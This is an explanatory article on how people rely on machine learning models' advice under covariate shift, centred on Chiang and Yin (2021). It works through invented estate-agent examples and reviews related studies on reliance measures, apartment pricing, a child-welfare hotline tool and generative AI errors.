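# How people rely on machine learning models under covariate shift (Chiang and Yin, 2021)

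## Covariate shift and appropriate reliance on a model

In AI-assisted decision making, a machine learning model recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. For example, a radiologist sees a program's reading of a scan before signing the report. The model has learned from past examples a rule for predicting the answer from the features of a case. The usual argument for leaving the decision with a person, as *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) describes it, is that the person can override the model when it errs. If people do this well enough, person and model together do better than either alone, which researchers call complementary performance. This is hard to achieve, and *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023), a survey of studies in which people saw a model's explanation along with its answer, found it in only a few.

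A model's errors also tend to cluster in cases unlike its training data. A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. In *You'd Better Stop!*, Chiang and Yin (2021) ran an experiment on how people use a model's advice under covariate shift, which is one form of distribution shift. Whether people in such an experiment rely on the model appropriately depends on how the shift changes the model's accuracy and how accurate they are on their own.

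### What shifts and what stays the same

*Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021) defines covariate shift as a difference in p(x) between the training data and the data in use, while p(y | x) stays the same. Here x is the features of a case, which statisticians call covariates, and y is the correct answer, so p(x) is how often each kind of case turns up and p(y | x) is the chance of each answer given the features. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to sort cartoons. Cases that resemble the training data are called in-distribution, and other cases are called out-of-distribution.

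The relation between features and answer can also change, which the textbook calls concept shift. Its example is soft drinks in the United States, where the right name for the same drink depends on the region. Concept shift can be invisible from the inputs, since the correct label for pictures of cats could change to "dog" without any change in the pictures.

The kind of shift a dataset has depends on how its cases were selected. Dockès and colleagues imagine a model that estimates the volume of a tumour from a CT scan. If the researchers discard noisy images, they select on the image, x, alone, so the relation between image and volume stays the same and the shift is covariate shift. If patients who received a low dose of contrast agent rarely enter the dataset, selection depends on something that alters the image independently of the tumour, so the relation in the training data differs from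 the one in the clinic.

Covariate shift can make a model's predictions worse even though the relation between inputs and outcome is unchanged, because the model only approximates that relation, and does so best where it has examples. Suppose sale prices rise steeply with floor area among small houses and level off among large ones. A straight line fitted to small houses will predict their prices well but give prices that are far too high for large ones. Dockès and colleagues call such a model over-constrained, because it can fit one region of the inputs or another, but not both. In theory, a model of the right form avoids this problem if it has enough training data. In practice, the rare region has few examples, so the data do little to constrain a flexible model there. Dockès and colleagues also trained models to predict who smoked among 90,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large health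 study. Predictions for older people were worse when the training sample was younger, but a flexible model did better than a linear one with or without the shift.

### An invented example

The following example is made up. An estate agency uses a model to predict whether each house will sell for more than $400,000. The model was trained mostly on suburban houses. It is right 90% of the time on houses like these, but only 60% of the time on unfamiliar ones, such as old farmhouses.

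The developer tests the model on a sample with the same mix as the training data, 95% familiar and 5% unfamiliar:

0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 60% = 88.5%

The agency then opens an office in the country, where 40% of the houses are familiar and 60% are not:

0.40 × 90% + 0.60 × 60% = 72%

Farmhouses now appear more often, but the model and what makes a farmhouse sell haven't changed. If interest rates had doubled and the same farmhouse now sold for less, that would be concept shift. An agent who relies on the advertised accuracy of 88.5% overestimates the model's accuracy by 16.5 percentage points on average, and by 28.5 points on farmhouses. The corrected average of 72% doesn't match the model's accuracy on either kind of house.

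The developer could have partly predicted this with importance weighting, which weights each test case by how much more common its kind will be in use than in the test. Here a familiar house gets a weight of 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42, an unfamiliar one gets 0.60/0.05, or 12, and the weighted score is 72%. But the developer would have to know the future mix. A test set of 1,000 houses would also include only 50 unfamiliar ones, so the 60% accuracy measured on them would have a standard error of about 7 points. If the test set had no farmhouses, the method would fail because, as *Dive into Deep Learning* points out, their weight would have to be infinite.

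### Reliance, trust and overreliance

Reliance is the observable act of following a model's advice. Trust is an attitude towards the model, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. The two often go together, but Schoeffer and colleagues stress that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. Time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also matter. For example, an agent with ten minutes to assess thirty houses may follow the model's advice on every one, even if she doesn't trust the model.

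*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) defines two common measures of reliance. Each participant answers, sees the model's answer, and may then revise their own.

- The agreement fraction is the share of all cases in which the final answer matches the model's.
- The switch fraction looks only at cases where the participant's first answer differed from the model's, and gives the share in which the participant changed to the model's answer.

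Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, regard switching as a stricter measure than agreement, because agreement also counts cases where the person's initial prediction already matched the model's.

Advertised accuracy affects how much people rely on a model, by both measures. Yin and colleagues had 1,994 people predict whether speed daters would want to meet again, with help from a model. Some participants read that its accuracy was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, and others read nothing about its accuracy. All of them saw identical predictions. Those who read 90% or 95% followed the model more than the rest did. Halfway through, everyone learned that the model had been right on 80% of the cases so far. The effect of the advertised figure then shrank from about 6% of the variance in switching to about 1.4%, but it did not disappear.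 An estate agent, who may wait months to learn what a house sold for, would have less evidence for correcting an advertised figure.

Neither measure shows whether following the model was a good idea. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, criticize both measures for this in a review of 22 studies. Each measure appears in eight of them, and the review finds little agreement on what should replace them. About half of the reviewed studies follow a scheme that counts it as overreliance whenever someone ends up with the model's wrong answer. About half follow one that leaves out cases where the person had already reached that answer alone, since the advice changed nothing.

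Grading reliance by results has a deeper problem. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applications with identical features and identical advice from the model. One borrower repays and the other defaults. Judged by outcome, following the advice was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although nobody could have told the applications apart. They prefer to grade the strategy. Reliance is appropriate when a person follows either the model or their own judgement, whichever is more likely to be right given the available information, even if it turns out to be wrong. Overreliance is following the model when one's own judgement is more likely to be right, and underreliance is the reverse.

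### Comparing the model's chances with one's own

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) quantify this idea in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They define a person's reliance level as the probability that the person chooses the model's answer when it differs from their own. The appropriate level is that of an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, knows how often each is right in such cases, and always picks the answer with the higher expected payoff. People over-rely on the model if their level is higher than this and under-rely if it is lower.

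When a question has only two answers and every correct answer is worth the same, the model is the better choice in a disagreement exactly when it is more accurate than the person on that kind of case, however much their mistakes overlap. The model's accuracy is the chance that both are right plus the chance that only the model is right, and the person's accuracy is the chance that both are right plus the chance that only the person is right. The chance that both are right is part of each sum, so whichever is more accurate is also more likely to be right when they disagree.

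On farmhouses, which are unfamiliar to both Ruth and Tom, Ruth's accuracy is 65% and the model's is 60%. She should stop following the model on these houses, because always adopting its answer would give her five fewer correct answers per hundred. Tom's accuracy is only 50%, so he should keep following the model even though it is now less accurate, because always adopting its answer would give him ten more correct answers per hundred.

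Now suppose Tom is right about 85% of familiar houses. The model's advantage over him is then 5 points on familiar houses (90% against 85%) and 10 points on unfamiliar ones (60% against 50%). The model's accuracy drops by 30 points after the shift, but Tom's drops by 35, so he has a stronger reason to follow the model than he did before.

His appropriate reliance level can rise as well. Suppose Tom knows half the suburban streets and is right 95% of the time there and 75% of the time elsewhere in the suburbs, which averages to the same 85%. Suppose also that the model is right 90% of the time on both kinds of street, and that its mistakes are independent of his. He should keep his own answer on the streets he knows and take the model's on the others, which means siding with the model in about 68% of their suburban disagreements. He knows none of the streets among the farmhouses, so there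 he should side with it in 100% of disagreements. An experimenter who sees people rely more on a model in unfamiliar cases therefore cannot call it overreliance without knowing how well the same people do unaided. The agreement fraction would be especially misleading here, because Tom's answers match the model's on 78% of suburban houses and 50% of farmhouses before he has seen any advice.

Bad reliance can come from a false belief or a poor choice, and Guo and colleagues argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance does not distinguish the two. If Ruth applies the advertised 88.5% to farmhouses and defers to the model, her choice is reasonable given her false belief. If she knows the figures are 60% and 65% but accepts the model's answer because she is in a hurry, she is making a poor choice despite a correct belief. For false beliefs, they suggest showing people the model's accuracy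 on held-out data, meaning test cases kept back from training. For poor choices, they suggest better incentives, or interfaces that make people think before accepting. The first suggestion needs care under covariate shift, because Ruth's false belief came from the accuracy on held-out data. People can also hold false beliefs about themselves. Tom, for example, may suppose that he judges farmhouses as well as he judges semis.

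Guo and colleagues separate two losses in experimental data: reliance loss, which comes from following the model too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. Tom's best policy in the suburbs gets 92.5% right, which beats both the model and Tom alone. If he always follows the model, he gets 90%, and the 2.5-point shortfall is all reliance loss. If he follows it in the right share of disagreements, 68%, but picks them at random, he gets about 88.4%. That shortfall is all discrimination loss, and it leaves him less accurate than if he always followed the model.

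The distinction changed the interpretation of at least one well-known experiment. Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 that people answering law-school admission questions with a model's help seemed to over-rely on it when it explained its answers. Guo and colleagues re-analysed the data and agreed that participants followed the model more often than they should have, but found that this excess reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting the model's answers on the wrong questions, which a general warning to trust the model less would have done little to prevent. A similar warning in the country office would make Ruth better on farmhouses and Tom worse.

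The framework assumes that the final answer is either the person's or the model's, which suits a yes-or-no question but not a price estimate, where people often settle somewhere in between. It also requires a record of what the person thought before seeing the advice. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 got this by asking people to answer first. Outside the laboratory, the advice often arrives with the case, as Schoeffer and colleagues note. People who have already committed to an answer may also cling to it.

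## What Chiang and Yin tested and found

Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin presented *You'd Better Stop!* at the ACM Web Science Conference (WebSci '21) on 24 June 2021. According to *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022), Chiang and Yin found that people relied on the model more on out-of-distribution cases, where it performed worse. Lai and colleagues call this surprising and note that few studies of people working with models had looked at distribution shift.

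Chiang and Yin's participants followed the model more on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones. People who ignored the shift would follow it about equally often on both, and people who allowed for the shift would probably follow it less on the unfamiliar cases. Lai and colleagues summarize the study in one sentence and don't give the task, the number of participants, the size of the difference or how accurate the participants were on their own. Even without those details, the direction of the difference is reason to ask why people would behave this way, but whether they were wrong to do so depends partly on their own accuracy.

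### Why reliance might rise as accuracy falls

People may follow the model when they think it is more likely to be right than they are. If so, their reliance will rise on unfamiliar cases whenever they lose more confidence in themselves than in the model. Suppose Ruth, the estate agent from the invented example, knows that she is right about 85% of suburban houses and 65% of farmhouses, and assumes that the model's advertised accuracy of 88.5% holds everywhere. She will think the model is 3.5 points better than she is in the suburbs and 23.5 points better on farmhouses. In fact it is 5 points better in the suburbs and 5 points worse on farmhouses. Because she overestimates the model's accuracy on farmhouses, she relies on it more for them when she should rely on it less.

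Several experiments are relevant to one or the other of these beliefs. None was about covariate shift, so using them to explain Chiang and Yin's result is an inference.

One reason people lose confidence in themselves is that unfamiliar cases are harder. The technology site Input, in *researchers have found people trust algorithms over humans*, quotes a study of three online experiments in which people relied more on an algorithm's advice, relative to a crowd's, as the task became harder. This remained true after the researchers controlled for the quality of the advice and the participants' accuracy and numeracy.

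An unusual house can make both the agent and the model less accurate, so when she has trouble judging one, she also has reason to doubt the model's prediction. Relying on a machine for harder tasks is often sensible when the difficulty doesn't affect the machine, as with a calculator, which stays accurate when the numbers get long.

### Judging a model by whether it agrees

People's confidence in the model could stay high because they have little evidence against it. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, studied how people judge a model when they get little or no feedback on its answers. This is common outside the laboratory. A college, for example, never learns how well a rejected applicant would have done. Lu and Yin hypothesized that people treat their own confident answers as correct and judge the model by how often it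 agrees with those answers. Psychologists had already found that people trust a human adviser more if the adviser mostly agrees with them on questions they feel sure about.

Lu and Yin used a speed-dating task like that of Yin and colleagues. They began with a pilot study in which 315 people rated their confidence in each prediction. This let them pick out dates on which people were confident and at least 80% of them made the same prediction. The majority was wrong on some of these dates.

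In the first experiment, new participants predicted the outcomes of 20 such dates and then of ten more, answering both before and after they saw the model's prediction. The model matched the majority prediction on 40%, 70% or 100% of the first 20 dates, depending on the group. Lu and Yin measured reliance over the last ten dates and gave no feedback on the model's accuracy. People relied more on a model that had agreed with them more often. The model with 100% agreement must have been wrong about every date that the majority got wrong, but its agreement on those dates still increased people's reliance on it.

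As Lu and Yin acknowledge, agreement can be good evidence of accuracy, provided the person and the model judge independently. But it is much better evidence when the person is usually right. The table shows how often the two would agree on questions with two possible answers if the model's mistakes were independent of the person's.

| | Model is right 90% of the time | Model is right 60% of the time |
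|---|---|---|
| Person is right 90% of the time | 82% | 58% |
| Person is right 55% of the time | 54% | 51% |

A person who is right 90% of the time can tell the better model from the worse one after a few dozen cases, because the better model agrees with her far more often. If she is right only 55% of the time, the two models agree with her almost equally often. So someone who sees mostly familiar cases at first may, with good reason, form a good opinion of the model, then find very little in the unfamiliar cases to change her mind.

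A user's good opinion of a model may not be justified on unfamiliar cases. Lai and colleagues cite a study by McCoy and colleagues of natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. State-of-the-art models had learned three unreliable shortcuts and performed at around chance level on examples where the shortcuts fail. A user who had seen such a model answer only ordinary examples would have had no sign of this problem.

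In their third experiment, Lu and Yin varied how confident people were on the dates where they agreed with the model and on those where they disagreed. Confident disagreements lowered reliance on the model if people had been sure about most of the dates where they agreed with it, but had no effect if they had been unsure about most of them. If the same holds under covariate shift, an agent who is unsure about most farmhouses would keep following the model even after it contradicted her on one of the few she was sure about.

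Feedback changes how people judge the model, but an overall accuracy figure could make their judgment worse under covariate shift. Lu and Yin's second experiment repeated their first, except that after 20 dates participants learned that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. Their reliance then depended mostly on this figure, and how often the model had agreed with them earlier no longer mattered. Lu and Yin warn that people who rely on such a figure may neglect useful evidence in their own agreements and disagreements with the model. Under covariate shift, a figure based mainly on familiar cases would also be too high for unfamiliar ones. The advertised figures that influenced participants in Yin and colleagues' earlier experiment were overall averages of this kind.

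Agreement and advertised accuracy can explain why people would keep a good opinion of a model on unfamiliar cases, but not why they would follow it more often than before. To do that, people probably also have to lose confidence in themselves, so the difficulty of unfamiliar cases seems likely to be part of the explanation.

### Changing the cases or changing the model

An experimenter can test this explanation by choosing how to create the shift. Suppose a model learns from suburban houses, and participants then use it on both suburban houses and farmhouses. If the farmhouses are harder for the participants too, they may be right to rely on the model more, as Tom was.

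Alternatively, all the participants could judge the same farmhouses, half of them with advice from a model trained on farmhouses and half with advice from one trained on suburban houses. Both groups would find the houses equally hard, so difficulty could not explain a difference in reliance. People who judged a model by how often it agreed with them would tend to rely less on the suburban model, provided their confident answers were mostly right, because it would contradict those answers more often. If people still relied more on the suburban model, neither difficulty nor agreement would explain it. Their greater reliance would also be much harder to defend, because both groups would be equally accurate on their own and only the model's accuracy would be lower.

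Lai and colleagues' summary is compatible with both designs, so it leaves open whether the result is evidence of overreliance.

### How much a reliance rate reveals

Higher reliance on a less accurate model does not necessarily produce worse decisions. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a model that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. For every three cases, the model is right on two, and people override it on one. They get all three cases right if they always override the wrong answer, but only one right if they always override a right answer. The same reliance rate is therefore compatible with any accuracy from 33.3% to 100%.

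The same reasoning limits how accurate people can be on any question with two possible answers. If the model's accuracy is *a* and people's final answers match the model's in a share *r* of cases, the people's accuracy must be between |*a* + *r* − 1| and 1 − |*a* − *r*|.

Suppose people follow a model on 70% of familiar cases, where it is right 90% of the time, and on 80% of unfamiliar cases, where it is right 60% of the time. Their accuracy must be between 60% and 80% on the familiar cases and between 40% and 80% on the unfamiliar ones. So although they follow the model more often on the unfamiliar cases, they could be as accurate there as on the familiar ones, and 20 points more accurate than the model alone. They could also be 20 points less accurate than the model. An experimenter has to check which of the model's answers they accepted to find out.

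If people follow the model on 80% of cases and it is right on only 60%, they must be accepting wrong answers on at least 20% of cases. They therefore fall short of appropriate reliance under a definition quoted by Raees and Papangelis, which is the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. But they may have had no way to tell which answers were wrong, as with Fok and Weld's two identical loan applications.

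### Whether the participants reasoned badly

Even a measured loss of accuracy would not show that people had reasoned badly. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* that researchers can attribute a loss to bias only if their experiment gave participants the information a rational person would need to find the best decision. Like Fok and Weld, they judge a decision by the information available at the time, not by its outcome.

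By this standard, participants need to know what they can choose, how the researchers will score each choice, and how the information on the screen relates to the outcome. Researchers can convey the last through a description or worked examples. Hullman and colleagues applied the standard to 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions. In 39 of them, the researchers drew conclusions about shortcomings in people's decisions, but only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information in at least one condition. The problem is therefore common in this field, though we can't infer from the count whether any particular study has it.

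This standard applies to the claim that people relied on the model too much, but not to the finding that they relied on it more in unfamiliar cases, because that finding only describes what they did.

The standard is hard to apply to experiments on covariate shift. If the researchers tell participants how accurate the model is on each kind of case, participants have the information they need about the model, but the experiment no longer tests whether they would have suspected the difference in accuracy themselves. If participants learn only the overall accuracy and have no reason to suspect a shift, following the model on unfamiliar cases may be their best decision, in which case the loss comes from the information the researchers left out.

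An imagined study described by Hullman and colleagues suggests a compromise. Participants use a model that predicts delays to help them decide whether to book a flight. Before they start, they see a set of past flights, each with its features, the model's prediction and what actually happened. Participants in a study of covariate shift could also see such examples and work out for themselves where the model tends to fail.

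However, the examples would have to include enough unfamiliar cases. Suppose participants see 100 past flights, 95 short-haul and 5 long-haul, and the model correctly predicts 60% of long-haul flights overall. There is about a one-in-three chance that it will be right on at least four of the five, and so appear at least 80% accurate on long-haul flights. A participant who studied the examples carefully could then reasonably conclude that the model was good at predicting them. With 50 long-haul flights in the sample, the chance of the model appearing that accurate would be well under 1%, and a participant who still followed it too often would be easier to fault.

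Scoring can mislead researchers as well. Hullman and colleagues point out that if participants don't know how researchers will judge their answers, they will guess, and different people will guess differently. If a study pays everyone the same amount, some participants may accept the model's advice on the hardest cases just to finish sooner. They would then rely on the model more in unfamiliar cases, even though their beliefs about it hadn't changed. If the researchers scored these participants on accuracy alone, they would be judging them by a goal that the payment gave them no reason to pursue.

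## Other experiments and a deployed system

No one appears to have published a direct replication of Chiang and Yin's experiment. The closest study, *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021), came out four months later and compared how often people agreed with a model on in-distribution and out-of-distribution cases. They agreed less often on out-of-distribution cases in two tasks and slightly more often in a third.

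### Younger defendants and shorter biographies

In one task, participants predicted whether a defendant released before trial would miss court or be arrested again. In another, they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the third, they guessed which of five professions a person had from a short online biography.

To create the shift, Liu and colleagues split each dataset by a single feature and trained a simple linear model on one part. The pretrial model learned only from defendants aged 25 or over, the reoffending model from those aged 26 or over, and the profession model from biographies of at least 281 characters. Younger defendants and shorter biographies served as the unfamiliar cases. Such a split would by itself produce covariate shift, but Liu and colleagues also selected test cases by their answers, to make each answer equally common, so the shift wasn't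 purely covariate. They also chose the splits that reduced the model's accuracy most, so the loss may be larger than a typical developer would see.

For each task, 1,296 participants recruited online judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases each. Half the participants saw the model's prediction with each case. One group of 216 had no help at any stage, so their results show how accurate people were on their own.

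| Task | People alone, familiar cases | Model alone, familiar cases | People alone, unfamiliar cases | Model alone, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial violation | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

The model's lead over people shrank on unfamiliar cases in all three tasks, and disappeared in the pretrial task. So these participants had less to gain from following the model on those cases, whereas Tom had more reason to follow it.

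On familiar cases, every group was less accurate than the model alone. On unfamiliar cases, participants were still less accurate than the model at guessing professions but about as accurate at judging defendants. A few groups were slightly more accurate than the model there, but never by a statistically significant margin, so the study found no complementary performance.

Agreement with the model was around 10 percentage points lower for younger defendants than for older ones. For biographies it was higher on the short ones, but by less than 4 points, and the difference was significant in only one of the six groups. The results also differed by whether the model was right:

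- In the pretrial task, participants agreed less with the model's wrong predictions about younger defendants, in every group. They also agreed less with its right ones, in every group except the one with no help.
- In the reoffending task, agreement with wrong predictions was significantly lower for younger defendants in three of the six groups, and agreement with right ones did not change significantly.
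- In the profession task, agreement with right predictions was higher on short biographies in five of the six groups. Agreement with wrong ones differed significantly only in the group with no help.

Only the profession task had a result in the same direction as Chiang and Yin's, and the extra agreement there was mostly with correct predictions, which is not overreliance.

### Agreement among people who saw no advice

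These figures are weaker evidence about reliance than they seem, because agreement with the pretrial model was lower for younger defendants even among participants who never saw its predictions. Those participants' lower agreement can't have come from relying on the model less.

Reliance could even rise while agreement falls. Suppose people would match the model on 60% of older defendants and 50% of younger ones without seeing its advice. After seeing it, they switch to the model's answer in 30% of disagreements about older defendants and 40% about younger ones. Their final agreement is 72% for older defendants and 70% for younger ones, although they relied on the model more for the younger ones.

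In the reoffending task, agreement was significantly lower for younger defendants in all three groups that saw no predictions, but in only one of the three that saw them. Perhaps the advice influenced people more on unfamiliar cases, as in Chiang and Yin's study. This is weak evidence, because a difference that misses significance may be nearly as large as one that reaches it. A proper test would use the switch fraction, but Liu and colleagues collected only one answer per case.

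The results also fit poorly with the idea that people rely more on a model when cases get harder. Agreement with the model fell for younger defendants, even though they were harder for people to judge. It rose slightly for short biographies, which were easier, at least for the group with no help. Liu and colleagues suggest that a short text leaves people unsure of themselves. That could be true even if people were more accurate, but the study reports no confidence ratings from the main experiment to test it.

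Participants in the two studies may also have known different things. Liu and colleagues describe Chiang and Yin's experiment as studying reliance when people are aware of distribution shifts, but Liu and colleagues did not tell their own participants which cases were unlike the training data. This difference makes the conflict more puzzling, since people who know about a shift have more reason to doubt the model on unfamiliar cases. Still, people can know about a shift without knowing how accurate the model is after it.

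### Apartments with too many bathrooms

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, recruited 3,800 people for four experiments on pricing New York apartments with the help of a linear model. In the first, 1,250 people practised on ten ordinary apartments, learning the real price each time. They then priced ten more ordinary apartments, followed by two unusual ones. One had one bedroom and two bathrooms. The other, which the researchers made up, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet.

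The model added $350,000 for each bathroom. That works fairly well for ordinary apartments, but it led the model to value the three-bathroom apartment at $1.5 million, $700,000 more than the same space with one bathroom. A straight line fitted to small houses fails in the same way when used on large ones. The experiment therefore resembles covariate shift, although it used two handpicked apartments rather than a changed mix of cases.

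On ordinary apartments, people who had the model were more accurate than a separate group who didn't, but less accurate than the model itself. On the two-bathroom apartment, people with the model corrected some of its error but were less accurate than those without it. The three-bathroom apartment had no real sale price, so the evidence that the model reduced people's accuracy comes from one apartment. It is still good evidence of overreliance, because the study measured how accurate people were without the model and everyone could see the odd layout. It doesn't show whether people relied on the model more for unusual apartments than for ordinary ones.

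Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues expected people to catch large mistakes more easily if they could see how the model worked. Some participants saw how much the model added or subtracted for each feature, while others saw only its prediction. Those who saw the workings stayed closer to the inflated price of the three-bathroom apartment. With the simplest version of the model, which used only bathrooms and floor area, their average estimate was $1.48 million. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

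In the third experiment, seeing the model's workings did not make people worse at correcting its error. Participants had priced all the apartments themselves before they saw the model, which may have made them look more closely at each layout. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers on the screen had distracted people in the earlier experiments. A fourth experiment supported this explanation, because seeing the workings again made people worse at correcting the error, but not when a message pointed out the unusual layout.

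In the first two experiments, participants also had to guess what the model would predict. Those who couldn't see how it worked guessed too low for the three-bathroom apartment, apparently because they assumed the model would account for the strange layout. The mistake may have helped them in this case by giving them a lower starting figure. But people who assume a model accounts for anything odd have little reason to doubt it on unfamiliar cases.

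Letting people experiment with a model didn't help much either. Some of Liu and colleagues' participants could change a defendant's details and see how the prediction changed. In the two crime tasks, these participants rated the model's help as more useful than those with a fixed explanation did. But they were no more accurate, and they agreed with wrong predictions just as often.

### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

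People who do a job every day may treat a model's advice differently from people recruited online for a few minutes. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a tool for its child-welfare hotline staff, who decided which reports to investigate. The tool scored the risk to children in each reported family from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was 18 or more, the tool flagged the case, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval *not* to investigate.

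The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, which led the tool to show staff incorrect scores for some families. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the staff's decisions with both the scores they saw and the scores the tool should have shown.

Staff investigated 57% of the cases that the tool had flagged by mistake, somewhat less often than the 66% for all flagged cases. They also seemed to recognize many families whose scores were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Of the cases they investigated, more than half of those scored too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

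The result for mistaken flags is less certain than the one for low scores. In a later analysis, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), the same researchers found only 41 mistaken flags among 10,946 reports. If the first analysis had a similar number, the 57% has a standard error of about 8 points, so the 9-point difference could easily be due to chance.

The later analysis also estimated that a mistaken flag more than doubled the odds that staff would investigate, compared with having no flag, though this fell short of the researchers' threshold for significance. Both findings could be true, since staff may resist wrong flags more than right ones and still be swayed by the wrong ones.

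Fogliato and colleagues add that the fault did not affect families at random. Families with wrong scores may have differed from others in ways that staff could see. So although staff did not follow the scores blindly, they may have been responding to other signs of risk without noticing that a score was wrong.

The fault changed what the tool's inputs meant while the mix of families stayed the same, so it was not a covariate shift. A zero that normally meant no history with the agency could now belong to a family with a long history. The relation between recorded inputs and risk had therefore changed, as in concept shift.

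The difference matters because staff still had the phone call and the correct records, so they could see a family's history even when the tool had missed it. Under covariate shift, the model would apply a wrong rule to correct records, so checking the records would reveal no discrepancy. A worker would have to know from experience that the model misjudged similar families.

Many of the hotline's staff had such experience because they had made these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well. Liu and colleagues' participants saw the same seven facts about each defendant as the model did, and most had presumably never made a bail decision. The stakes were also far lower for them. Hotline staff had to weigh things besides risk, such as recent investigations and available resources, so they might override a score they believed.

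Training alone may not protect people from bad advice. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes an experiment in which nurses rated how concerned they were about intensive-care patients. Compared with working without AI, they did 53% to 67% better when the AI predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. So the hotline staff's separate sources of information may have mattered more than their training.

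In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded middling scores but paid attention to extreme ones. If that holds elsewhere, a model that errs on unfamiliar cases will mislead people most when its wrong scores are extreme.

### Errors by generative AI

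The models used in Liu and colleagues' study, the apartment study and the hotline each did one narrow job with a simple statistical method. People now use general-purpose systems for many kinds of tasks, usually without knowing which tasks resemble the training data. Three studies from 2026 are relevant, though none compared how much people relied on a model for cases inside and outside its training data.

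In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written requests. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

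Average bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. A bid of 27 cents breaks even if the tool succeeds 54% of the time, and a bid of 21 cents breaks even if it succeeds 42% of the time. So a drop in observed success from 90% to 50% lowered the break-even rate by only 12 points. Participants had to write their own requests, so some may have doubted themselves more than the tool. Others may have bid low to avoid losing money. But people who react this weakly to failures might also be slow to notice that a model is less accurate on a new kind of case.

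Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to deter people more than failures on hard ones, because they are more surprising. Bids averaged 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that was not significant. Easy failures did lower people's expectations of AI on a questionnaire, so trust changed without a detectable change in reliance. The main comparisons averaged bids over all the diagrams, so they don't show whether people who had seen the tool fail on hard diagrams became warier of hard ones specifically, which is the adjustment people need to make under covariate shift.

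*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) suggests that this kind of selectivity is hard to produce. The study compared four ways of presenting AI advice, and appropriate reliance rose from 61.8% with the plainest to 66.9% with the most detailed. People followed correct advice more often, but there was no detectable improvement in how often they overrode wrong advice. When they overrode the AI, they were more than twice as likely to introduce a mistake as to fix one. A gain that comes only from following correct advice would shrink on unfamiliar cases, where less of the advice is correct.

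A person who has learned how much weight to give a model in one area may need to relearn it in another. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tested formulas that combined human and AI forecasts, fitting each on some topics and trying it on a new one. Some did worse on the new topic, while others matched or beat a formula fitted to that topic. The relation between human and AI forecasts sometimes changed sharply between topics, in ways the researchers found hard to anticipate.

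## Tests of ways to correct reliance on unfamiliar cases

A remedy can lead people to follow a model less often on all cases, or only on those where they are more accurate than the model. In the country office from the invented example, where 60% of the houses are farmhouses, Ruth gets 72% of her predictions right if she always follows the model and 73% if she always ignores it. She gets 75% right if she follows it only on suburban houses. A fall in overall reliance therefore doesn't show that a remedy has worked.

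### Teaching people about the model

People who know that a model learns from examples might suspect that it does worse on cases unlike those examples. Chiang and Yin (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, tested this by giving laypeople a short tutorial before they made decisions with a model's help. Some participants got no tutorial, and the tutorials differed in how interactive they were and how much they covered. After a tutorial, participants who were good at the task relied less on the model for out-of-distribution cases, which reduced their overreliance. The weaker participants' reliance did not change, which may have been right for any who were still less accurate than the model, as Tom was on farmhouses.

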